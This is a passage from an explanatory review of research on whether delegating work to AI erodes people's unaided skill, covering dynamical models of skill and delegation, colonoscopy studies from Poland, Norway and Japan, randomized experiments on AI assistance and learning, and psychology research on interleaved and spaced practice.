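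The long-run loss depends on the assumption that skill falls in proportion to the work delegated. In the table, the manager's 26% delegation adds 19 units of output through the AI, so the worker ends up below 100 only if she loses more than 19% of her skill. If she lost only 10% of her skill by delegating a quarter of her work, her output would settle at 109. People probably keep some skills with very little practice and lose others quickly. Caosun and Aral chose their values for illustration and did not fit them to data. They also assume that using AI never builds skill, which they name as a limitation.

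### When delegation does no harm

Caosun and Aral sort deployments into five regimes by whether none, part or all of the work is delegated, and whether output ends higher or lower than without AI. The last two columns below show their formulas for β = 1, with κ = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and S̄ = 1.

| Regime | Their example | α if γ = 1 | α if γ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation | plumbing, complex negotiations | below 0.75 | below 0.75 |
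| Partial, output ends lower | entry-level financial analysis with AI drafts | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.75 to 1.05 |
| Complete, output ends lower | customer service scripts | never | 1.05 to 1.15 |
| Partial, output ends higher | experienced doctors with diagnostic AI | 1.25 to 2.75 | never |
| Complete, output ends higher | data entry, standard letters | above 2.75 | above 1.15 |

Delegating work to a tool reduces output when the tool is of intermediate strength. A weak tool does no damage because nobody uses it, and a strong enough tool makes up for the skill it displaces. A doctor who works with a good diagnostic system may lose some unaided skill and still treat patients better than before. In data entry, the skill disappears entirely and output is still higher. Workers can still lose when output rises, because a clerk who has stopped entering data by hand can no longer sell that ability to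 another employer.

A low γ means the tool is almost as useful on the last task as on the first. As the tool improves, people then switch from partial to complete delegation before complete delegation becomes beneficial, so over some range of tool quality they hand over everything and end up worse off. The examples are Caosun and Aral's guesses about where jobs fall, and nobody has measured α, β or γ for any of them.

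β decides whether a loss of skill corrects itself. When it is above 1, skilled people gain most from AI, so a worker whose skill slips has less reason to delegate, and practice brings some of it back. This is a balancing loop. When β is below 1, the least skilled gain most. They delegate most, lose skill and delegate more. Caosun and Aral show that this reinforcing loop can split a workforce for good, with people above a tipping threshold reaching their full potential and people below it losing all their skill.

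In their example, with a potential of 5 and β = 0.3, the threshold is at a skill of about 1.67. This threshold follows from the equations only if the decision-maker puts no value on future skill. At the example's stated discount rate of 10%, even a complete beginner does better by never delegating, with a discounted output of 25 compared with 15 if she delegates everything.

### Why two equally skilled people can end up far apart

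Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning Under AI Delegation*, an early version of *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model people who do not plan ahead. No manager sets the share of work that goes to AI. The person's skill, the level of delegation and the AI's skill, A, all range from 0 to 1.

change in S = S(1 − S)[(1 − u)(1 − S) − ΔuS]

change in u = ρu(1 − u)[(1 − S)² − (1 − A)²]

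Skill grows on the tasks a person does herself and fades on those she delegates, and Δ sets the strength of fading relative to learning. Her expected error is (1 − S)², and the AI's is (1 − A)². She delegates more when the AI's error is smaller than hers and less when it is larger, and ρ sets how fast she adjusts. The factors S(1 − S) and u(1 − u) keep skill S and delegation u between 0 and 1 and slow their change near either end.

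Without AI, skill in this model climbs to 1 from any starting point above zero. If an employer fixed the delegated share u, skill would still have only one resting level, (1 − u)/(1 − u + Δu). With Δ = 2, someone who always delegates a fifth of her work settles at 0.67. She returns to full skill if the delegation stops, so fading alone doesn't create a trap.

The second stable state appears because the share of work a person delegates depends on her skill. Someone whose skill is below the AI's, A, makes larger errors than the AI, so she delegates more, practises less and loses more skill, until she has none and delegates everything. Someone clearly above A delegates less, practises more and moves further ahead. The boundary between the two outcomes passes through the point where a person is exactly as skilled as the AI and delegates a share of (1 − A)/(1 − A + ΔA).

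With Huang and Vishnoi's default values, A = 0.5 and Δ = 2, that share is one third. Suppose two people start with a skill of 0.5, equal to the AI's. The one who begins by delegating 30% of her work ends up fully skilled and delegating nothing, while the one who begins at 36% ends up with no skill at all. For a beginner with a skill of 0.2, the boundary is much lower, at about 7%. At every step, all three do whatever produces the smaller immediate error.

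A better AI lowers the boundary. If A rises to 0.8, someone as skilled as the AI can safely start by delegating at most 11%, and someone with a skill of 0.5 has to start lower still, so the person who was safe at 30% no longer is. The period in which AI helps also gets longer, which gives a learner more time to conclude that the arrangement works. In one of Huang and Vishnoi's examples, this period jumps from about 1.5 to 4 time units when the AI's skill reaches about 0.78.

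The same equations limit how much output a dependent person loses. Someone who delegates everything makes the AI's errors, which amount to 0.25 if A is 0.5, 0.04 if A is 0.8 and 0.0001 if A is 0.99. Better AI makes more people dependent while reducing how much each of them loses, as long as it stays available. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a person who starts out less skilled than the AI gains from it at first and eventually does worse than she would have done alone. Their proof assumes that practice takes people all the way to 1 and that the AI always stays below that. If most people could never become as good as the AI, those who delegated would remain ahead.

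Two extensions of the model address obvious objections. The first is that people learn from the AI's answers. If that learning is half as strong as the fading of skill, and the AI's skill A is 0.8, someone who delegates everything keeps a skill of about 0.27 instead of zero, but the low-skill state still exists. The second is that real AI systems are uneven. An AI that is perfect on 96% of tasks and useless on the rest has an average skill of 0.96. Because the model squares errors, people in it treat this AI as if its skill were 0.8, so they delegate less and are less likely to become dependent.

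Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate each quantity from records of repeated tasks, but their only worked example uses figures they acknowledge are invented. They point out that unaided skill can't be estimated from finished work, because people choose which tasks to do themselves, so an estimate would need randomly chosen tasks done without AI. They also name results that would count against their model, such as finding that a person's position relative to the boundary doesn't predict her later unaided work.

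### Slow recovery and the 20% rule

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a similar pair of equations but add the influence of colleagues.

change in S = a(S + ε)(1 − S)(1 − u) − bSu

change in u = u(1 − u)[c(K − S) + dū]

Here a is the speed of learning (0.05 per step in the baseline), b is the speed of forgetting (0.03), and K is the AI's capability. People delegate more when K exceeds their own skill S, and c sets how strongly they react. ū is the average share of work people delegate, and d is the strength of the pressure to match it. Learning is proportional to S + ε, so people who know less learn more slowly. The constant ε, set at 0.01, allows someone with no skill to start learning again.

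Slow recovery follows from that assumption about learning. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of work without AI to recover. They put the time to regain half of full skill at about 2,000 steps in one place, and recovery at 77.8 in another. Solving their skill equation with no delegation gives about 92 steps to go from zero to 0.5. Complete delegation takes about 100 steps to bring a fully skilled person down to 0.05, so recovery takes about as long as the loss. It would still be discouraging to watch, because skill reaches only about 0.08 halfway through those 92 steps.

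Their best-known number is a threshold of about 0.85 for K, the AI's capability. They simulated 100 people for 200 steps, with each person starting at a skill of about 0.8 and delegating about 10% of their work. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80. It ended at 0.59 with K at 0.85, at 0.16 with K at 0.90, and at 0.05 with K at 0.95.

The equations alone don't produce such a drop. For any K below 1, full skill and complete dependence are both stable, just as in Huang and Vishnoi's model. In the simulation, random fluctuations push people across the boundary between these states, and the value of K at which this starts presumably depends on their initial skill. The threshold ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92 across different settings. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model, but they also place real AI systems on the scale by dividing the systems'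 scores on four benchmarks by human scores. This puts GPT-4, a language model from 2023, at 0.86. The ratio is a poor substitute for K, which in the equations is a capability that people compare with their own skill at their own work.

In one version of the simulation, the AI fails at random, and everybody has to work without it for one step each time. With K at 0.9, average skill ended at 0.127 when the AI never failed and at 0.346 when it failed in a quarter of the steps. Park and colleagues describe this as people growing stronger through failures, but the simulated people began at about 0.8, so the failures only reduced a large loss of skill.

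The second result is the 20% rule, which requires people to do a fixed share of their tasks without AI.

| Tasks kept free of AI | Skill at the end |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The paper's introduction says that keeping 20% of tasks free of AI preserves most human capability, but the simulation doesn't support this. At 20%, people end with a skill level of 0.305, which is 92% higher than with no rule but less than a third of full skill and well under half of what they started with. They need to keep 40% of tasks free of AI to stay above half of full skill.

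Even 0.305 is probably too high. If people permanently delegated the other 80% of their work, their skill would end up below 0.01 in Park and colleagues' equation with its baseline values. To keep substantial skill, they would have to do more than 37.5% of their work themselves. The simulation also assumes that AI can do only about 70% of tasks, a limit missing from the printed equations, and people presumably keep practising on the rest. Doing a fifth of the work without AI sustains a skill of 0.20 in Caosun and Aral's equation, and 0.11 in Huang and Vishnoi's with Δ = 2. None of the three models supports the claim that one day a week is enough to preserve most of a skill.

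Park and colleagues use more real data than the other two papers, but the data do not bear on the threshold. To estimate forgetting, they took a single drop in performance from each of four published studies and solved for the value of b that reproduces it. They acknowledge that a solution always exists with one unknown and one number. They report that the values differ by a factor of about 25, but the smallest is a rate per month and the largest is a rate per training session.

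They also fitted the skill equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries in PISA, an international school test, between 2003 and 2022, using the share of people online as a measure of delegation. With three parameters, the equation accounted for about 95% of the variation in 102 scores, and a standard comparison that penalizes extra parameters favored it over simpler curves that had more parameters. But scores can fall for many reasons, and going online is a very loose stand-in for handing schoolwork to a machine. More importantly, the fit takes delegation as given and leaves out the equation for how people choose it. Without that equation there is no loop between skill and delegation, so there is no threshold.

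### The loops of 2001 in the new equations

The new models contain the shortcut, the delay and the reinvestment loop of Repenning and Sterman's model, in different forms.

| | Shortcut | Delay | Reinvestment loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repenning and Sterman's 2001 model | skip improvement work to produce more | capability wears away gradually | low capability leaves less time for improvement |
| Caosun and Aral | delegate for the gain in output today | skill covers half the distance to its new level in 2.3 years | present if β is below 1, reversed if it is above 1 |
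| Huang and Vishnoi | delegate when the AI makes smaller errors | skill fades gradually, most slowly near 0 and 1 | people less skilled than the AI delegate more and practise less |
| Park and colleagues | delegate when the AI is more capable, or because colleagues do | people forget 3% per step at most | the same, strengthened by colleagues |

The 2.3 years follow from Caosun and Aral's choice of κ, so they are no more a measurement than the thresholds are.

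Unlike the 2001 model, the AI models have no output target for people to miss. People delegate because it gives a better result today, even if nobody is pressing them, much as the software managers at Sigma overloaded their teams by taking small, sensible steps. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a person who delegates everything also keeps producing work of the AI's quality, so her results, unlike those of a neglected plant, would not prompt anyone to intervene.

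People could also spend the time that delegation saves on learning, as they did in Repenning and Sterman's successful programs. In Park and colleagues' model, people have two skills and can spend all the time saved on one practising the other. Their total capability rises modestly when AI is good at only one skill, but they lose both skills when AI is good at both, however they use their time.

### Whether bringing back unaided work lowers output first

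In Caosun and Aral's model, cutting back on AI always lowers output at first. A manager who accounts for lost skill stops delegating before today's output reaches its maximum, so taking tasks back lowers it immediately. Suppose the worker in the earlier table has settled at an output of 93 and then stops using AI. Her output drops at once to 74, the most her remaining skill can produce. It returns to 93 after about 4.5 years and eventually reaches 100. If she instead halved the delegated share to 12.5%, her output would drop to 85 and return to 93 after a little over three years.

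A recovery like that doesn't prove that cutting back was right. If α is 2 instead of 1, a worker who decides for herself delegates 62.5% of her work and settles at 123. If she stopped delegating, she would drop to 37.5 and then climb steadily to 100, but she would stay permanently below 123.

Park and colleagues have no equation for output, so their model can't produce a dip. They set the productivity lost on a day without AI at about 20%, but give no derivation for that number.

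In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a person who is better than the AI makes smaller errors as soon as she takes work back, so her performance doesn't dip. A person who is worse than the AI makes larger errors at first and may never recover.

| Share delegated | Expected error at once | Expected error in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 70% | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 30% | 0.26 | 0.16 |
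| 5% | 0.34 | 0.01 |

If she delegates 80% of the work, as under the 20% rule, her errors are larger than if she had delegated everything from the first day, and they keep growing because a fifth of the work is too little practice to maintain even a skill of 0.4. If she delegates 30%, she improves for a long time but still makes more errors than the AI would have made alone. She ends up making fewer errors than the AI only if she does more than 89% of the work herself, and then her errors are at first more than eight times as large as the AI's.

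## Measurements of what people can do unaided after using AI

The mathematical models assume that people lose unaided skill when they delegate work. To check this, researchers have to take the AI away and then test people. A poor result can have three causes. People may have lost a skill they once had. They may never have acquired it, because the AI did the work they would have learned from. Or they may still have the skill but make less effort once the help is gone. Effort might return to normal by the next morning, while someone who never learned the skill has to start from the beginning.

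### Polish colonoscopies on days without AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and their detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced software in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The doctors then worked with the software on some dates and without it on others. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

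| Period | Colonoscopies | Share with an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the software, the detection rate was 6 percentage points lower than before, and the data are compatible with a true drop of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. But the study was observational and used past records, and it included no center that went without the software over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed.

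The two groups of patients differed, but probably not enough to explain the drop. The median age fell from 62 to 59, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Over the whole study, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to explain the drop, the share of older patients would have had to fall by almost 30 percentage points. The later group also included more men, who have more adenomas, so the rate should have risen. A bigger problem is that the reason for the examination is unknown for more than a third of the patients.

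The number of diagnostic colonoscopies also rose, from 795 to 1,382, because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers gave the freed slots to people on the waiting list. Doctors may have hurried, or the people on the waiting list may have been less ill than those who had gotten appointments earlier. But because screening had stopped, the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies did. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would help show whether they hurried.

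The rate fell furthest at the two centers where it had been highest, at one of them by 12 points from 39.7%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones, but that cannot easily explain why the rate fell at all four centers. About two-thirds of the drop came from the five women, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate among the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance.

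Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost a skill. They still did 648 diagnostic colonoscopies without it, not far below the earlier 795, and three months is a short time to forget something after decades of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less focused and less motivated without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI. A habit of waiting for the marker to appear could form quickly and might also disappear quickly.

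In a letter under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) read the result more favorably. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. If that had happened here, results should have been better at least on the days with AI, but the rate on those days was 25.3%, no higher than before the software arrived. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as a way of generating hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

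### Later studies in Norway and Japan

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish colonoscopy study. Two other colonoscopy studies looked for the same effect and did not find it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

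| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors appear to have kept part of their gain, but the three with the lowest rates at the start did only 56 of the group's 476 colonoscopies in the last phase. The gain almost disappears after adjusting for which doctor did each examination. The study could also have missed a modest loss, since the data for the experienced doctors are compatible with a rate as low as about 23%.

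Differences between the two studies could explain their different results. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after people stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Finally, the Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm, and the growths the Polish doctors missed may have been mostly small, since the number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed almost the same, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after.

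The less experienced doctors did their final colonoscopies in the study about two years after entering it, on average. If doctors at that stage normally improve over two years, this group's flat result would mean that they failed to learn something. But Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stayed level after their first 300 colonoscopies, which would make the result normal. Finding out which explanation is right would require a comparison group that worked for the same two years without AI.

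*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) tracked detection from 2021 to 2023 at a Japanese center that had the software in half its examination rooms. It compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 similar ones without it. The adenoma detection rate without AI did not decline over the three years, and doctors who had started at 25% or higher improved. The study covered 53 doctors and was not randomized (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026).

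*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, calls the result reassuring but notes that the team included developers of the software and that no beginners took part. It also places the Polish decline mainly among less experienced doctors, although all 19 were highly experienced. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raises a more serious problem. Doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often in the group without AI, and the cancers more than twice as often. The letter attributes this to the software distracting doctors with trivial growths. But doctors presumably seldom overlook an invasive cancer, so the two groups of patients may have been less alike than the matching suggests. If so, the comparison would also be less reassuring about skill.

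### A quarter of an hour with an AI assistant

In a randomized experiment, chance decides who gets AI, so a busy winter or a change in patients affects both groups alike. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, people solved 15 fraction problems. About half had a GPT-5 assistant for the first 12, then lost it without warning for the last three, while the control group did all 15 without help. The assistant already had the solutions, so anyone using it could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The second experiment repeated this with improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions.

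| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and those with AI could pass this check by copying. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the control group lost far more of its weaker members. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on three easy problems that everybody did without help beforehand. They also gave the control group a sidebar with solutions people had already seen, and took it away at the same point as the AI. The gap in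 solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping became too small to distinguish from chance.

Skipping accounts for only part of the lower scores. In the reading experiment, people who had used AI solved about 83% of the problems they attempted, compared with 90% in the control group. If they had skipped as rarely as the control group, they would have solved about 82% of all problems instead of 76%, closing roughly half the gap. The rest comes from wrong answers, which could reflect carelessness or a lack of practice. The control group had just worked through a series of similar problems by themselves, and many of the people with AI had not. The loss of an old skill is the least likely explanation, because adults do not forget fractions in 15 minutes.

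In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked people how they had used the assistant.

| Use of AI | People | Solved unaided | Change from own first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | −11 points |
| For hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | +5 points |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | +11 points |
| Control group, no AI available | 277 | 77% | +1 point |

The researchers caution that this comparison does not establish a cause, so it doesn't show that asking for answers does the damage or that asking for hints is safe. The 37 people who ignored the AI did better than the control group, which had no AI. Those who ignored it were probably different to begin with, perhaps more determined, even though their first test scores were similar. The people who asked for answers may have been different too.

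The test came immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of AI use, so we don't know whether the effect lasted an hour. Participants earned the same amount however many problems they solved, so skipping problems didn't reduce their pay. Paying for correct answers would help show how much of the gap came from differences in effort, and a second test a day later would show whether the gap persisted.

### Learning something new with AI

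Another trial comes closer to separating skills that people never acquire from skills they lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 mostly junior software engineers into two groups and had them learn Trio, a code library for programs that handle several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before, so they had no skill in it to lose. One group had a chat assistant based on the language model GPT-4o, and the other had only web search and the documentation. Everyone completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz.

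The group with AI scored about 50% on the quiz and the group without it about 65%, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*. The blog Engineer's Codex reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, with about a 1% probability of a gap that large if AI made no difference. The gap was widest on debugging questions. This is a problem because people will need coding skills to catch AI systems' errors, as Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers ran the trial, points out.

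AI saved the programmers little time. The Decoder reports that they took about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without, and Engineer's Codex gives medians of 19.5 and 23 minutes. Neither difference was statistically significant. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. These are small subgroups of a group of 26, and people chose how to use the tool. The quiz also came right after they first used Trio, so the trial can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of working with Trio.

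The experiment closest to the better-before-worse pattern took place in high schools. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Liu et al., 2026), a review, describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand mathematics students. Access to a tutor based on GPT-4 raised their performance on practice problems by 48%, but on a later exam without AI they scored 17% lower than students who had practiced without AI. A version of the tutor designed to support learning reduced the harm. The review also cites another randomized trial, by Barcaui, in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework still did worse some time afterwards.

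Few experiments last for months. The same review mentions a semester-long trial with 329 students, but its researchers randomized the type of AI feedback, so the trial is mainly evidence about how to give help. *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous conference submission, summarizes a study by Kosmyna and colleagues in which 54 people wrote essays over four months with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. People who switched from ChatGPT to writing alone showed weaker brain activity of a kind associated with attention. The sample is small, and this brain activity is a measure of engagement, so it is weak evidence of how well they could still write.

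### Support staff during software outages

Some people keep what they gain from AI after they lose access to it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI tool in stages. The tool, which suggested replies during customer chats, raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by about 15% on average, with the largest gains among the least experienced and least skilled.

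The software sometimes broke down, and the researchers used these outages to test unaided work. Agents who had been using the tool still worked faster during outages than they had before they got it, so they kept some of the improvement without the tool. The evidence is observational, but agents didn't choose when outages happened, which removes one of the worst problems with such studies. The test is narrow, though. Speed in a chat isn't the same as being able to solve an unfamiliar problem, and agents who expect the tool back shortly have little reason to get discouraged.

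The difference between the support agents and the programmers may come from the kind of work. The same customer problems recur, and the tool drew on the conversations of the company's best agents, so a new agent saw good answers many times and had to use them each time. The programmers met each idea once or twice, and some never had to understand it. No one has tested this explanation by giving both kinds of task to the same people.

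Two smaller pieces of evidence point the same way. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI judged their attempts and guided them, the reverse of delegation. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, enough to lift an average person above about five-sixths of the others. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI did better colonoscopies later. They studied only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result.

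### Pressure, reinvestment and the tipping threshold

The experiments with students and programmers show that AI can leave people with less unaided skill than they would otherwise have had. The evidence that experienced workers lose skill they already had comes mostly from the Polish study. A fall in skill becomes a capability trap only if it leads to further falls, and researchers have hardly begun to measure the feedback loops that would cause them.

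Pressure for output was mostly absent from the experiments. Liu and colleagues told participants that wrong answers carried no penalty. Shen and Tamkin asked both groups of programmers to work as quickly as possible, so their trial cannot show whether pressure leads people to delegate more or learn less. A simple way to find out would be to give some participants a deadline and others plenty of time, then test everyone without AI.

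Reinvestment is just as hard to see in these studies. The programmers saved too little time to spend any on learning, and none of the studies tracked what people did with the time AI saved them. They also didn't check whether people who had become worse at unaided work then delegated more. Liu and colleagues expect that they would, since working alone feels slower and harder to someone used to instant answers. They could have tested this by returning the assistant after the last three problems and counting how often people asked it for solutions.

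The models also predict that output with AI may end up lower than it was before AI, once skill has worn away. The Polish study comes closest to testing this directly. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations on days with AI, compared with 28.4% before the software arrived. After adjustment, the difference could be chance, and the changes in workload and patients affect this figure as much as the other one. This kind of comparison would still reveal the problem, but few employers keep the data for it, because they usually stop keeping records of performance before AI once everyone has it.

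To provide evidence for a tipping threshold, a study would have to follow many people for years and show that small early differences grew. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) comes closest. It examines the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025 for signs that AI had replaced practice. Ordinary users with stronger signs improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among those who had been on teams for two elite contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics.

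This split could come from a threshold that separates strong programmers from everyone else, or from selection, which the paper favors. The elite contests admit people for skills they already have, so they may pick out those who used AI to learn and leave out those who used it instead of learning. Codeforces results may also include the AI's work, because the site doesn't enforce any restriction on AI. Performance without AI is a better measure. Among recent entrants who reached the collegiate contest, those whose practice had shifted most toward the suspicious pattern tended to perform better without AI. The pattern can apparently appear in the practice records of both people who are learning and people who have stopped.

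## Measures that keep people practised, and what they cost at first

If people lose skills through lack of practice, the obvious remedy is to make them practise, which means doing without some help they could have had that day. Psychologists have studied a similar tradeoff for decades, because harder ways of practising often lower scores during training but raise them later. Their best experiments measured a method's immediate effects, its later effects and the learners' opinions of it. Trials of AI tools have often left out one of these measurements.

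### Mixed problems and grouped problems

In 2007 Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor taught college students to calculate the volumes of four unfamiliar solids, such as a wedge and a spheroid. *Strengthening the Student Toolbox*, the American Federation of Teachers' guide to study methods, describes the design. One group solved all its problems about one solid before moving on to the next, as most textbooks arrange them. The other group solved the same number of problems in mixed order and never had the same kind of problem twice in a row. Both groups practised in two sessions a week apart and took an exam a week after the second.

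Samani and Pan (2021), in *Interleaved practice enhances memory and problem-solving ability in undergraduate physics*, tried the same change in a real course with 350 students. For four weeks, one lecture section did grouped homework and the other did mixed homework, and then they swapped. Each stage ended with a surprise test of three new problems harder than the homework.

| Course | Practice score, grouped | Practice score, mixed | Later test, grouped | Later test, mixed |
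|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volumes of solids | 89% | 60% | 20% | 63% |
| Physics, weeks 1–4 | 74% | 69% | 43% | 54% |
| Physics, weeks 5–8 | 76% | 67% | 27% | 47% |

In all three rows, a teacher who saw only the practice scores would have chosen the worse method. In the first row, the mixed-practice group did about as well in the exam as in practice, while the grouped-practice group's score fell by more than three-quarters.

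The likely reason is that a student who has just solved three wedge problems already knows which formula the fourth one needs. She practises using the formula but not choosing it, and an exam requires both. Mixing also spreads problems of the same kind over a longer time, which in itself helps memory. *The Effects of Interleaved Practice* (Taylor and Rohrer, 2010) therefore reports an experiment in which two groups of children had the same spacing. Mixing still lowered practice scores, but it doubled scores a day later. The children's errors suggested that mixing had made them better at matching each problem to its procedure.

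The physics results are a little weaker than they look in the table. Samani and Pan analysed only the students who had handed in every assignment, about 83% of the class, and compared two lecture sections in each stage. Few students got the test problems entirely right, whichever homework they had done. But the advantage moved to the other section when the sections swapped homework, which a difference in talent between the sections can't explain. Samani and Pan also cite a randomized trial in 54 classrooms that found a large benefit for mixed algebra and graphing homework.

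*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews such experiments and separates performance from learning. Performance is what a teacher can observe during training or just after it, and it fluctuates. Learning is the relatively permanent change that lets someone use the skill later and in other settings. Either can improve without the other, so practice scores are a poor measure of the stock of learning. For example, rats that wandered through a maze without reward for ten days seemed to learn almost nothing, but once they found food there, their errors dropped at once to the level of rats that had been rewarded all along.

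A student's homework score matters little, so a dip in it does little harm. Workers often practise by doing their actual jobs, and then somebody bears the loss when their performance dips. The British postal service faced this problem in the 1970s, when Baddeley and Longman studied how to teach its staff to type the new postcodes. Staff whose training was spread over many days remembered the keystrokes better but needed more days to reach any given speed, so a manager waiting for trained typists would have preferred the intensive course.

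### How learners rate the two methods

After each assignment, Samani and Pan asked the physics students how well they had learned the material. In the first stage, 57% of the ratings for grouped homework were "well" or better, compared with 51% for mixed homework. In the second stage the figures were 48% and 40%. The students also correctly judged the mixed homework to be harder.

Experiencing the results doesn't necessarily change such opinions. *The Myth that Blocking One's Study or Practice by Topic or Skill* (Bjork and Bjork, 2019) describes an experiment in which people learned the styles of 12 landscape painters from six paintings each. Each painter's works appeared either one after another or scattered among the other painters' works. People then had to identify the painters of new pictures. About 78% did better on the painters whose works had been scattered, but 78% said afterwards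 that grouping had helped as much or more.

Later experiments tried to correct this belief. When the researchers told people beforehand that 90% of participants do better with scattered paintings, 60% still rated grouping at least as good as scattering. In another version, people saw their own scores and had to explain them.

| | People | Most common explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Did better on scattered painters | 45 | those painters were easier to learn (58%) |
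| Did better on grouped painters | 20 | grouping is the more effective method (80%) |

People treated a result they expected as evidence about the method and explained away one they did not expect. A manager makes a similar mistake when he takes a burst of output as proof that his staff had been slacking, though the people in the first case had no career at stake and had the right answer on the screen.

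A poor rating from users is therefore weak evidence of whether a training measure works. It does help predict whether they will keep using the measure, which may matter as much if its use is voluntary.

### Practice that is hard and does not help

Making practice harder doesn't guarantee a later benefit. In *Evaluating the effect of instruction and practice schedule*, beginners learned to read electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. On a delayed test taken by 51 students, those who had practised one kind of tracing at a time scored 34%, while those who had mixed practice scored 24%. Perhaps the students had not yet learned what each abnormality looked like, and so could not benefit from practice in telling them apart.

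Bjork and Bjork report that, in laboratory studies, grouping examples by category tends to work better when the hard part is finding the feature that defines a category, and mixing categories tends to work better when the hard part is telling them apart. When people learned to recognise painters' styles, seeing a few examples of each in a row and then mixed ones worked as well as mixing throughout. A trainer could therefore start with grouped examples, which are easier, and probably lose nothing.

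The benefit of spreading practice over time also varies with the task. Dunlosky and colleagues (2013) reviewed the evidence on study techniques and reported that, across 254 studies, people recalled 47% of the material after spaced study and 37% after massed study. But they add that the effect is small or absent for very complex tasks, such as controlling an airplane. Much of the work that people now hand to AI is closer to controlling an airplane than to learning a list of words.

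### Making people answer before the AI does

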